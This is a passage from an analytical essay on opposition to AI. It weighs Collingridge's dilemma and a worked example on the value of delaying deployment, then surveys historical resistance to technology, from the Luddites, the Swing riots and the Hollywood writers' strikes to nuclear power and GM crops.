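Technologies become entrenched partly because they come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many, and partly because people adapt to them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that a technology attracts groups with an interest in keeping it, and that these groups obstruct later attempts to control it. A hospital that replaces its typists with transcription software soon has no typists to go back to, and a utility that builds a power plant for a data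 center wants the data center to stay open.

The dilemma can be used to argue against early resistance as well as for it. If nobody knows enough in the early years to justify controlling a technology, nobody knows enough to justify fighting it either. Collingridge's solution was to stop relying on predictions and favor decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and then undo it at little expense.

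Collingridge's advice supports early resistance to some kinds of AI much more than others. Genus and Stirling list the features he thought made a technology inflexible: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, ties up a lot of capital and needs specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. A giant data center also has most of these features, but a school's chatbot subscription has hardly any. The school can cancel the subscription next year, although its pupils' habits may be harder to change.

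Collingridge also noticed that forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Energy planners who expect demand to grow build extra power stations just in case, customers get used to plentiful supply, and demand grows. Something similar may be happening with AI. The AI Now Institute complains that cloud companies have added AI features to their business customers' software automatically and then raised the price. A company that counts those customers as evidence of demand will conclude that it needs more data centers.

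A less famous part of Collingridge's work helps opponents most. He thought that societies learn about technology by trial and error, and that this requires different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". On this view, the veto over robots that the Hyundai union demanded would have given the people most likely to notice a mistake the power to make the company correct it.

Croy identified a flaw in the argument. If people can't predict the effects of a new technology, they also can't predict what keeping it easy to correct will require, or whether the mistakes will be bad enough to justify that. He concluded that the dilemma rests on an exaggerated view of people's ignorance, because most technologies are neither complete mysteries nor fully understood. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908.

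For many uses, AI is closer to the electric car. The AI Now Institute points to more than a decade of evidence on automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice, and argues that newer products come from the same incentives and fail in the same ways. This is a fair answer to Croy for software that judges people, but a weaker one for AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, because nobody has a decade of experience with those.

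People who know nothing about the technology can still consider who is selling it. Diehl's *The AI Backlash is to be Expected* lists the industry's recent promises, including social media, cryptocurrency, the metaverse and gig work, and concludes that the public is right to start from distrust. The list includes only disappointments, so anyone who used it to estimate the risk would overestimate it. The same industry also produced online maps and video calls, which have mostly been good for people.

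### What waiting is worth

A simple calculation helps to show when it makes sense to hold back. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system. Suppose that deploying an AI system now has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100. The expected result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

Suppose instead that waiting costs 1 and reveals which case holds. People then deploy the system only if it is safe, so the expected result is

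0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

Waiting is much better, even though the system would probably have been fine. But if the possible loss is only 5, deploying now gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, which is slightly better than waiting.

| Choice | Expected result if the harm costs 100 | Expected result if the harm costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −1 | 8.5 |
| Wait and learn which case holds | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then choose | −1 | 7.5 |
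| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

With these odds, waiting is the better choice whenever the harm would be greater than 10. An opponent can therefore be quite optimistic about AI and still want to hold it back, if the unlikely harm is large enough.

The harm from a flawed deployment depends heavily on how long it lasts. A flawed hiring program might do 5 units of harm if the employer drops it after a month, and 100 if a whole industry uses it for ten years. Following Collingridge's advice means moving from the left-hand column to the right-hand one. A company that wants to deploy early can follow it too, for example by signing short contracts and keeping enough experienced staff to take the work back.

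The case for waiting also depends on somebody learning from the delay, a condition critics usually say less about. By Collingridge's own account, the harms of a technology become clear mainly through use. If every town pauses and nobody runs a trial, they all give up the benefits of earlier use and learn nothing. Reid Hoffman's case for early release is strong here, because one town can learn by watching another only if some town goes first.

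Waiting can still be worthwhile if it doesn't reveal every danger. If it gives a warning in only half of the harmful cases, people avoid half the danger, and the expected result is 9 − 1 − 0.05 × 100 = 3, which is still better than deploying at once or never deploying. If it gives a warning in only one harmful case out of five, the expected result falls to zero, the same as never deploying. So a moratorium is much easier to defend if it funds trials or inspections than if it only sets a date.

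The calculation also assumes that whoever makes the decision bears the whole loss. Suppose a company keeps the entire gain of 10 but would pay only 5 of the 100 in damage, leaving the public with the other 95. The company's expected result is 8.5 from deploying now and 8 from waiting, so it deploys, even though the expected result for everyone together is still −1. This can happen without any miscalculation or unusual greed. It is a good reason to give the public a say or, as Diehl suggests, to make companies legally liable for the damage they cause.

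### Whether critics must offer an alternative

Diehl defends the backlash but complains that the critics' rhetoric is much more developed than their policy proposals. He asks whether they want to ban certain kinds of neural networks, which he thinks would probably violate the First Amendment. Besides liability, he would like them to consider fines for training on copyrighted work without permission, mandatory audits of training data, and taxes on automation that displaces workers.

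Organized critics now have many policy proposals. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) offers local governments options that include temporary moratoriums, conditional permits, zoning changes, noise controls and protection for water supplies. *Artificial Power* calls for firm limits on the most harmful uses of AI and an end to companies evaluating themselves.

These policies are mostly restrictions, however, and the objection can also be a harder one: a person who opposes an AI tutor or an AI doctor might owe an alternative to the child without a tutor and the patient without a doctor. Whether they do depends on how bad things already are. Robert Williams didn't owe the Detroit police a better method of catching thieves. The table gives "never deploy" a score of zero, which assumes that life without the system is tolerable, and in that case opponents don't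 have to propose an alternative. If life without it is miserable, the score should be well below zero, and opponents need to say what they would do instead.

Some opponents have tried to describe what they want instead. *Artificial Power* ends with a chapter that pictures a better world under eight headings, including good jobs, shared prosperity and a strong safety net, and calls for innovation without AI at the center. Much of the chapter describes futures that people stand to lose, and it says little about who would build them or what they would cost. In the *Democracy Now!* interview, Taylor says that she and her co-author, Naomi Klein, would use a crash to demand a transformation of public services, as Americans did during the New Deal. This is more definite, but it depends on a crash. The Brookings essay contains far more questions than proposals.

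Critics who only want to stop or delay a deployment don't need to propose an alternative, at least when the status quo is bearable. Those who want to reshape AI have to say how it should change, and those who want compensation have to say at least how much and who should pay it.

### The people who pay for delay

Croy also objected that some problems can't wait. When time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, he thought it could be at least as reasonable to go ahead in a way that is harder to correct later. People who die while a treatment waits for approval are victims of caution. They are easy to overlook because nobody can usually say which of them the treatment would have saved, whereas people who are wrongly arrested can be identified.

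Delay of this kind raises the loss from waiting above 1 in the calculation. If the possible harm is 100, waiting remains the best choice until that loss reaches 9. If the possible harm is 20, deploying now has an expected result of 7, and waiting stops being worthwhile once the loss exceeds 2. Urgency therefore overturns the case for caution much more easily when the possible harm is moderate than when it is severe.

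Opponents have two decent replies. The AI Now Institute says companies overstate AI's benefits, from cancer cures to economic growth, and promising a cure is certainly not the same as having one. But a 10% chance of a cure matters, just as a 10% chance of disaster does, so critics can't count only the disaster. Bender and Hanna tend to split "AI" into separate tasks, which gives opponents a better reply. No patient dies because a police department waits a year for facial recognition, so people can delay that system while welcoming the software that helps radiologists.

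Data centers are harder to oppose selectively, because the same building can serve drug researchers and advertisers. The AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* argues that giant data centers mainly benefit the world's wealthiest corporations. This may be true of the profits, but it doesn't show what the computing power would have been used for. By Collingridge's argument, opponents should resist data centers early because they are among the hardest parts of AI to undo, but they are also where resistance is least able to spare the useful applications.

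### A machine that can't do the job and takes it anyway

Critics of AI often say both that it doesn't work and that it will take people's jobs. On the jacket of *The AI Con*, the answer to whether AI will replace all our jobs is "LOL". In the book, Bender and Hanna write that AI is threatening stable careers and replacing them with gig work.

AI can take a person's job even if it does the work worse, as illustrators who lost work to inferior images found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker costs 100 and does work that brings in 120, for a profit of 20. A program costs 10 and does work half as good, which brings in 60. The profit is now 50, so the employer makes more by replacing the worker. Employers can accept even lower quality when the people affected have no alternative. Someone applying for public benefits, for example, can't go to another provider if the government's software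 is bad. The AI Now Institute says AI is mostly used "on us, not by us".

Critics who say AI works badly face a conflict when they also ask for a share of the gains. In this example the worker has lost 100 and the employer has gained 30, so even a tax that took the whole gain would replace less than a third of the lost wage. If the program did excellent work and brought in 150, the employer could keep paying the worker's full wage and still make twice the original profit. Someone who believes AI works badly should therefore try to stop it, because bad automation leaves too little to compensate people with. Bargaining for a share is reasonable for someone who believes it works well. The Brookings essay leaves the conflict unresolved when it asks how society will distribute the value from "as yet unfounded promises of productivity growth".

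The critics' forecast of a collapse makes the effect on jobs even harder to predict. *Artificial Power* said in 2025 that AI companies were losing money on every user they gained. If the program's price rose above 40, the employer in the example would make more from the worker than from the program and would have a reason to rehire the worker, who might have left the trade by then. If machine intelligence gets as cheap as Sam Altman expects, the job won't come back.

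## What resistance by workers has achieved

Workers have fought machines since at least 1675, when weavers in the Spitalfields district of London spent four days breaking and burning new looms. Opponents of AI who want to change what employers install, what governments allow and what workers earn can learn from what such fights achieved.

### More winners than losers

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that workers who fight machines rarely win. One of its examples is Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano. In the early 1470s, he wrote to the Doge, Venice's ruler, to attack the printing press, but the Doge ignored him. He objected that cheap books let young girls read Ovid and that printers were taking his living as a scribe, since monasteries like his earned a lot of money from copying manuscripts.

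Transformer's explanation is that few Venetians were scribes, but every Venetian who could read stood to gain from cheap books. Similarly, most British people in the 1810s bought cloth, but few were skilled textile workers. The winners far outnumbered the losers and gained enough to ignore the losers' complaints. Transformer expects this to happen again with AI. Law students will hate software that does junior lawyers' work, but most people will pay lower legal fees.

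This is a good explanation of why workers seldom stop a machine permanently, but it explains much less about compensation. When winners greatly outnumber losers, the losers struggle to stop a machine, but they are also fairly cheap to compensate. If a million people each save £1 a year on cloth while 10,000 weavers each lose £30, the buyers gain £1,000,000 and the weavers lose £300,000. The buyers could repay the weavers in full and still keep 70% of their savings.

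### The Luddites

The Luddites are the best-known machine breakers, and their name is now an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology. The first Luddites, in Nottinghamshire in 1811, knitted stockings on hand-worked frames. Their trade had used these machines for about two hundred years, so they weren't objecting to a new invention. According to Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they wanted fair piece rates, jobs reserved for people who had served an apprenticeship, and wages in cash instead of goods. They also wanted employers to stop using larger frames to make "cut-ups", a cheap, low-quality product.

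The workers had few legal ways to make these demands. As Macmillan's *Zooming In* explains, Parliament had banned trade unions and collective bargaining in 1799. It had also repealed many older laws that protected wages and apprenticeships.

In February and March 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold first protested by taking the jack-wires out of employers' frames. They left the wires in churches as "hostages" until the employers behaved better. When that failed, a crowd broke about 60 frames in one night. Two weeks later, a public meeting condemned the violence but agreed to put piece rates back up. Trade then got worse, and employers brought in more wide frames, which allowed them to replace men with lower-paid women. In November, a group broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell, even though the defenders shot one of them dead. The attackers destroyed all the wide frames but didn't touch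 the standard ones.

The knitters and employers made several more agreements, but these failed because some employers didn't keep them. An employer who paid the agreed rate had to compete with others who paid less, and the knitters had no union or law to hold all employers to the same terms.

The Luddites took their name from Ned Lud, a legendary apprentice. In the story the historian Randall recounts, Lud was told to "square his needles", meaning adjust his frame, and flattened it with a hammer.

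In 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire, where workers were more hostile to the machines themselves. The Yorkshire croppers, highly skilled men who trimmed cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that did the same work mechanically. Around Leeds, they took only a fortnight to destroy most of the frames outside the largest mills or scare the owners into disabling them. The owners of the largest mills could defend them. Two Luddites died in a failed attack on Rawfolds mill in April, and croppers later murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

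The government sent 12,000 soldiers, far more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain in 1808 (Hobsbawm, 1952, *The machine breakers*). Parliament also raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from 14 years' transportation to death. This repression and the strength of the big mills ended organized machine-breaking in the textile trades, although isolated attacks continued into 1816.

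Historians disagree about whether the Luddites lost because the public was against them. Transformer says they got little support outside the communities directly affected, and that both houses of Parliament passed the measures against them by overwhelming majorities. Only a few thousand people took part, at a time when textiles employed as many as a million. Hobsbawm claims that people of all classes sympathized with machine breakers. His best evidence is that nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a single Luddite, although many small employers must have known who had broken their frames. Some of them may have kept quiet out of fear, but the votes in Parliament are even weaker evidence of public opinion, because most people couldn't vote. Hobsbawm thinks the factory owners won because the state backed them.

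### Engels' pause

Industrialization eventually made British workers much richer, but few of the men who broke frames in 1811 lived to enjoy much of the gain. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Average real wages didn't grow between 1800 and 1830. They rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900, faster than output per worker, but a man who was 25 in 1811 was 54 by 1840.

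*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses newer data and finds a much smaller gap between productivity and wage growth. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12%. Allen estimates that workers' share of national income fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, but Crafts finds that it rose slightly, to 60.2%.

Allen and Crafts disagree largely because they adjust wages for different prices. Allen uses the prices of what workers bought, while Crafts uses the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper. Crafts's method is the right one for measuring how workers and owners divided the national income, but Allen's is better for measuring how well workers lived, because cheaper cotton didn't make their food cheaper. Crafts's work therefore weakens the claim that machines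 moved income from workers to owners, but he agrees that living standards improved very slowly. He attributes this to slow productivity growth and a fast-growing population.

Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. *Industrial Revolution and AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) reports that handloom weavers benefited when machines took over spinning and yarn got cheaper. Then factories adopted power looms, and the weavers' pay and conditions collapsed. The economist David Ricardo, who had believed that machines would necessarily help workers, changed his mind after seeing this. The same could happen to an illustrator or programmer whom AI makes more productive today.

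Allen thinks wages eventually rose because high profits paid for enough investment to meet the new technology's requirements. In his account, neither riots nor reforms were needed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put more weight on workers' power. They argue that automation raises wages only if it also creates new tasks for workers or enough hiring elsewhere, and that wages are unlikely to rise when workers can't push for their share.

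British workers gained more power later in the century. Parliament extended the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, and gave trade unions a secure legal status in 1871. These reforms can't have ended the earlier pause in wage growth, because wages were already growing by then. But they may help explain why wages grew 1.61% a year between 1860 and 1900, while output per worker grew only 1.03%. So winning votes and union rights may do more for workers than breaking machines, though it takes much longer.

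### Collective bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm thought the Luddites' defeat had given people the false idea that machine-breaking never worked. He described much of it as "collective bargaining by riot". Before national unions existed, workers scattered across many villages found it very hard to organize a strike, and hungry neighbors could easily take their places. Breaking the employer's equipment guaranteed that work would stop. Some workers had no objection to the machines they broke, while others were trying to keep new machines out.

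| Dispute | What workers did | What they got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| West of England weavers, 1726–27 | Destroyed wool, cloth and tools | An agreement, approved by Parliament, that gave them most of what they wanted | Hobsbawm |
| Northumberland miners, 1740s | Burned machinery at the pithead | A sizeable pay rise | Hobsbawm |
| Coal miners, 1765 | Smashed machines and set coal on fire | The right to choose a new employer when their annual contract ended | Hobsbawm |
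| Somerset textile workers, 1776 and 1781 | Protested against spinning jennies, which spin many threads at once | A delay in widespread use until the late 1780s | Griffin |
| Wiltshire shearmen, 1802 | Went on strike and burned mills | A delay of several years at most mills | Griffin |

Threats probably prevented some pay cuts as well. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he didn't think mine owners in the northeast could reduce wages without risking the destruction of the mines and their machinery. A list of riots like this one omits the cuts that employers never dared to make, so it understates what workers achieved. It may also overstate their success, because historians are more likely to notice disputes that ended in famous concessions.

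Some workers tried to change how a technology was used, much as critics of AI do now. In Lancashire between 1778 and 1780, machine breakers spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which people could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. They accepted the invention but wanted to control where people used it and who owned it. Factories spread anyway, so the machine breakers at best gained some time.

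### The Swing riots

Farm laborers were more successful against threshing machines in 1830 than the Luddites had been against textile machines. Laborers spent the winter threshing by hand, separating grain from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could thresh as much as five could by hand.

The attacks began in August 1830, when a gang in Kent broke a threshing machine after warning local farmers to stop using them. A court sentenced the men to just four days in jail, which encouraged other laborers. The movement got its name from threatening letters signed "Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

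Caprettini and Voth examined whether threshing machines had caused the riots, which also followed a bad harvest and a revolution in France. They located machines using farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared those locations with the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of parishes without one.

This comparison doesn't prove that machines caused riots, because farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or some other factor may have encouraged both. The researchers therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they hadn't been more violent before then. This is good evidence that the machines helped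 cause the riots.

The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method suggests that each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, but the simpler comparison suggests about 0.4. One reason for the difference is that most of the machines did not appear in newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements that mentioned one.

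Caprettini and Voth also found, more tentatively, that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes close to manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Laborers apparently tolerated the machines better when they had another way to make a living.

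The rioters won pay rises, but farmers soon cut wages again. Some landowners began renting small plots to laborers as modest compensation. The rioters' main achievement was to delay the return of threshing machines, which Griffin writes didn't come back into general use in many districts until the early 1840s. An earlier draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but the published version leaves this out, so the ten-year delay is the safer claim.

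The laborers were severely punished for it. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the standard history, Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 19 executions, 644 prison sentences and 505 people transported to Australia. Griffin thinks they badly underestimated how many machines the rioters broke, which would make the movement larger than they described.

The delay is awkward for Transformer's argument, because people who ate bread far outnumbered people who threshed grain. It probably happened because many farmers didn't much want the machines, which barely paid for themselves and weren't worth the risk of a burned barn. Hobsbawm quotes a Wiltshire official who reported farmers leaving their machines out for the mob to destroy. The Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, scolded magistrates for recommending that farmers stop using them. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can tell how much of the success was due to the laborers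 and how much to employers' reluctance to use the machines.

Opponents of AI should therefore expect the most success where the buyer gains little from the technology. A company may drop a mediocre chatbot after some complaints if the savings are only a few dollars, but it will put up with many more complaints if the technology halves its costs.

### When rulers sided with the guilds

Workers stopped machines much more often before the Industrial Revolution, when rulers were on their side. In *The Technology Trap*, Frey (2019) writes that craft guilds opposed inventions that could make their members obsolete, and that rulers usually supported the guilds because they feared unrest. As late as the early nineteenth century, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology, according to *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a FEPS review of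 the book. Guilds kept out new technology for much of the medieval period, according to an article on VoxEU, an economics site. The article describes the Luddites as the end of this tradition, since European governments had begun to rule against the guilds about fifty years earlier.

Frey thinks Britain industrialized first partly because a new commercial class had gained political influence there. The British government had more to gain from machines than from keeping craftsmen happy, and it sent soldiers to protect the machines.

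This supports Hobsbawm's view that which side the state takes matters more than the number of winners. It also shows that workers can stop technology and leave nearly everyone worse off. Guilds protected their members' jobs by keeping out machines, but the members' grandchildren stayed poor. Average incomes in Spain hardly grew between the first and eighteenth centuries, and Frey thinks opposition to new technology was one of many reasons for this kind of stagnation.

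### Hollywood's writers

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, used a legal strike to win much the same kind of protection that the Nottinghamshire knitters had wanted. Its members stopped work for 148 days, according to Carpenter's *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract*. Their demands included minimum numbers of writers on shows, and those about AI were among the most closely watched.

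Under the Writers Guild's contract, AI isn't a writer and nothing it produces counts as literary material, as Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. So a studio can't hand a writer an AI-generated script and pay the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and can't force them to use a program such as ChatGPT, according to the Guild's magazine, *Written By*. The contract didn't ban AI, and writers may use it themselves if the studio agrees.

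These terms changed how studios used AI by removing one of the ways it could save them money. The knitters had tried to do the same when they objected to cheap cut-ups and unapprenticed labor. The writers had an advantage because the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers bargains for all the major studios at once. No major studio can undercut the others by ignoring a contract the Alliance has signed, as some employers in Nottingham had done with their terms.

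The Writers Guild's 2023 contract did not settle whether studios could use writers' scripts to train AI. The Guild only reserved the right to argue that this was forbidden, according to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*.

When the contract came up for renewal in 2026, the two sides reached a deal within weeks and without a strike (Fortune, 2026). The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* says the new contract keeps all of the 2023 protections. The contract also requires companies to notify the Guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates material. The Guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers, but the companies don't have to pay anything. Hyundai's workers got a similar promise of talks about robots.

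Health insurance was a much bigger part of the 2026 negotiations. The Guild's health fund was in trouble because medical costs had soared and a shrinking industry employed fewer writers. The companies agreed to contribute $280 million in new money. In return, the Guild accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one, according to Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026) reports that members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456.

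The writers kept what they had won, while the Luddites and the Swing rioters mostly failed to keep their pay rises. But the AI terms protect the pay and credit of writers a studio hires, and don't oblige a studio to hire anyone. The contract also runs until May 2030, which is a long time to wait for another chance to bargain over AI training.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Transformer concedes that AI differs from looms in ways that could help its opponents. AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who are a much larger share of the population than skilled textile workers were and have far more influence over politics and the media. Most Luddites couldn't vote, and their unions were illegal. Some professions also resemble guilds, since the law already limits who can practice medicine or represent a client in court. Their members could use those rules to keep AI out,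 or at least to insist on supervising it.

Professionals may also have less power than this suggests. *Book review*, a discussion of Frey's book on GreaterWrong, disputes his fear that workers will block technology again, arguing that unions are much weaker than guilds were and that governments now care a great deal about international competition. Professionals' influence also depends partly on employers needing them. Hobsbawm observed that employers usually brought in machines when business was good and workers could easily find other jobs. When hard times returned, the machines had their own trained operators, and the old craftsmen could no longer stop production. Professionals who wait to resist until AI has replaced many of them could lose their power in the same way.

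The other big difference is that displaced workers may find no other work. A Transformer reader argues in a comment that AI can also automate the industries that used to hire people displaced by machines, and that Engels' pause could therefore become permanent. Nobody knows yet whether this forecast is right. If it is, the Swing riots suggest that the backlash will be fiercer than in the past, because machines caused the most unrest where people had the fewest alternatives.

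In a blog post for LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that governments consider better welfare and more alternative jobs, rather than slowing technology down. That is sensible if there are other jobs to expand. If AI can do most of those too, people without jobs will have to rely almost entirely on welfare, and they will have to win it without being able to strike.

Transformer's argument also gets weaker as AI gets more powerful. If AI replaces only junior lawyers, they lose and everyone else gets cheaper legal advice. If it replaces most knowledge workers, a large part of the population will lose their salaries, and for many of them lower prices won't make up for the loss. Unlike any earlier group of machine breakers, the losers could then be numerous, well educated and used to getting their way.

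## Technologies that public opposition stopped or changed

Most people who fought machines before 1900, like the Luddites, were defending their own pay. Since 1945, opposition to new technologies has come more often from neighbors, consumers and scientists worried about safety, and they have won some large victories.

Many writers on AI doubt that such victories can last. In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, writes that with technologies as general as AI "proliferation is the default". He compares holding them back to King Cnut ordering the tide to retreat. Harrison (2023) replied in *Efficacy of AI Activism* with short case studies of protest. Harrison points out that even if every useful technology eventually spreads, it matters whether that takes one year or 300.

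The cases below show whether opponents changed what companies built or what governments permitted. Their success or failure often doesn't match whether they were right.

### Why people remember the failures

Opposition to new technologies can seem to fail more often than it does, because people forget many of the fights it won. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people oppose 100 new technologies and stop 30. The other 70 become part of daily life, so later generations remember 90% of those fights, but only 10% of the fights over the 30 technologies that never arrived. They remember 63 failures and 3 successes, so opposition seems to have failed 95% of the time, although it failed 70% of the time.

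*Innovation and Its Enemies* (Juma, 2016), the best-known history of the subject, argues that economic worries often lie behind people's stated fears about health, morals and safety. It has chapters on coffee, the printed Qur'an, margarine, farm machinery, electricity, refrigerated food and recorded sound, all of which are now ordinary. Only the last two technologies it covers, genetically modified crops and salmon, are still much disputed. Anyone who treated these chapters as a random sample would conclude that resistance almost always fails, though Juma doesn't hold that view.

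The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking around. This method can show that restraint is possible but not how common it is, because it leaves out cases in which people didn't hold back.

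Some disputes over technology end without either side winning. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a recurring cycle of worry about children and new media. The public becomes alarmed, and politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory from the last panic. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and everyone worries about that instead. In 1941, when Americans already owned 44 million radios, the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies. People kept their radios, nobody settled whether Preston was right, and parents began to worry about comic books and television instead.

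Orben's cycle explains why a worry fades, which has little to do with whether it was justified. This history therefore doesn't show that worries about AI are just another panic. Orben has since argued that research on digital technology moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account, according to the University of Cambridge.

### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power wanted countries to stop building reactors and close existing ones, and in Italy both happened. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and that the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new reactors, 94% of voters rejected them.

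German opponents of nuclear power took much longer. Their movement began with a local campaign against a plant at Wyhl and helped create the Green Party. A coalition that included the Greens decided on a slow phase-out, but Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision. Then the Fukushima plant in Japan melted down in 2011, huge crowds protested in Germany, and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections. Merkel returned to a phase-out, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. France had protests too, but its government had adopted a huge nuclear program in the 1970s without public or parliamentary debate, and the protesters achieved much less.

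The effects of protest are harder to separate from those of cost in the United States. Activists blocked individual plants, starting with one at Bodega Bay in California in the 1960s, but never won a national ban. Instead, reactors became too expensive. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built.

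Protest can't explain all of that increase. The Cato Institute notes that costs also rose in France, Canada and West Germany as they built more reactors, though less steeply. French protesters were fairly weak, so something else must have pushed up costs there. But protest probably explains part of the American increase. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants cost more to build where politics was more pro-environmental, while coal plants did not. If those states were just expensive places to build, their coal plants should have cost more too.

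Opponents of nuclear power also had rich allies. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that reactor building fell sharply after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. In the United States, fossil fuel companies then donated more to campaigns, and members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches after the accident, but didn't talk more about other threats to public safety.

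Chernobyl can't have caused the American halt, however. Apart from two reactors in Georgia, every reactor the country has completed was under construction by 1978, eight years before the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the disaster as just one of the industry's troubles.

In hindsight, this victory looks like a costly mistake wherever coal filled the gap. By the figures AI Impacts uses, coal causes about 25 deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes 0.03. The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year. If it moved a fifth of that from coal to nuclear, it would avoid

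800 × 25 = 20,000

early deaths a year. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would avoid only about 2,000. In Germany, closing half of the reactors led to an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year and $3.4 billion in annual operating and climate costs. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion.

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in nuclear plant construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, though they warn against taking the number literally. They decline to say whether the world is worse off overall, because nobody can reliably value the harm from a rare disaster. They also find that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that older reactors have more accidents. Campaigners who stopped safer new plants may therefore have prolonged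 the risk of accidents.

### Genetically modified crops

Europeans who opposed genetically modified (GM) crops largely succeeded in getting them out of fields and shops. Public opinion turned against the crops between 1996 and 1999, and by 1999 European governments had in effect stopped approving new ones. When Harrison was writing, European farmers planted only one GM crop and grew 0.05% of the world's total.

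Opponents of GM crops won against wealthy companies without a disaster to point to. Monsanto, the American company that led the industry, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though unrelated to GM crops, made people uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing to animals and food. Campaigners attacked Monsanto as unjust more than they described the crops as dangerous. It also helped that shoppers had little to lose, because the early crops mostly saved farmers trouble with weeds and insects, and a supermarket that refused them could stock ordinary food instead.

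Europeans lost fairly little by refusing GM crops, but Golden Rice could do more good than the crops they refused. Scientists engineered this rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Greenpeace and some farmers' groups campaigned against the rice, arguing that varied diets and supplements were better remedies. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, two decades after its inventors announced it, but a Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024.

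Opponents were only partly to blame for the delay of Golden Rice. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be much use, and plant breeders needed years to produce good local varieties. But the case for blocking it was much weaker than the case for keeping herbicide-resistant soybeans out of Europe, because the people who stood to benefit had fewer good alternatives.

### Supersonic airliners and human cloning

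In 1971 the US Senate stopped funding the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that had already received more than $1 billion of public money. More than 30 environmental, labor and consumer groups had lobbied against it. Harrison thinks that these groups played some part but that the plane's technical problems and soaring costs may have mattered more.

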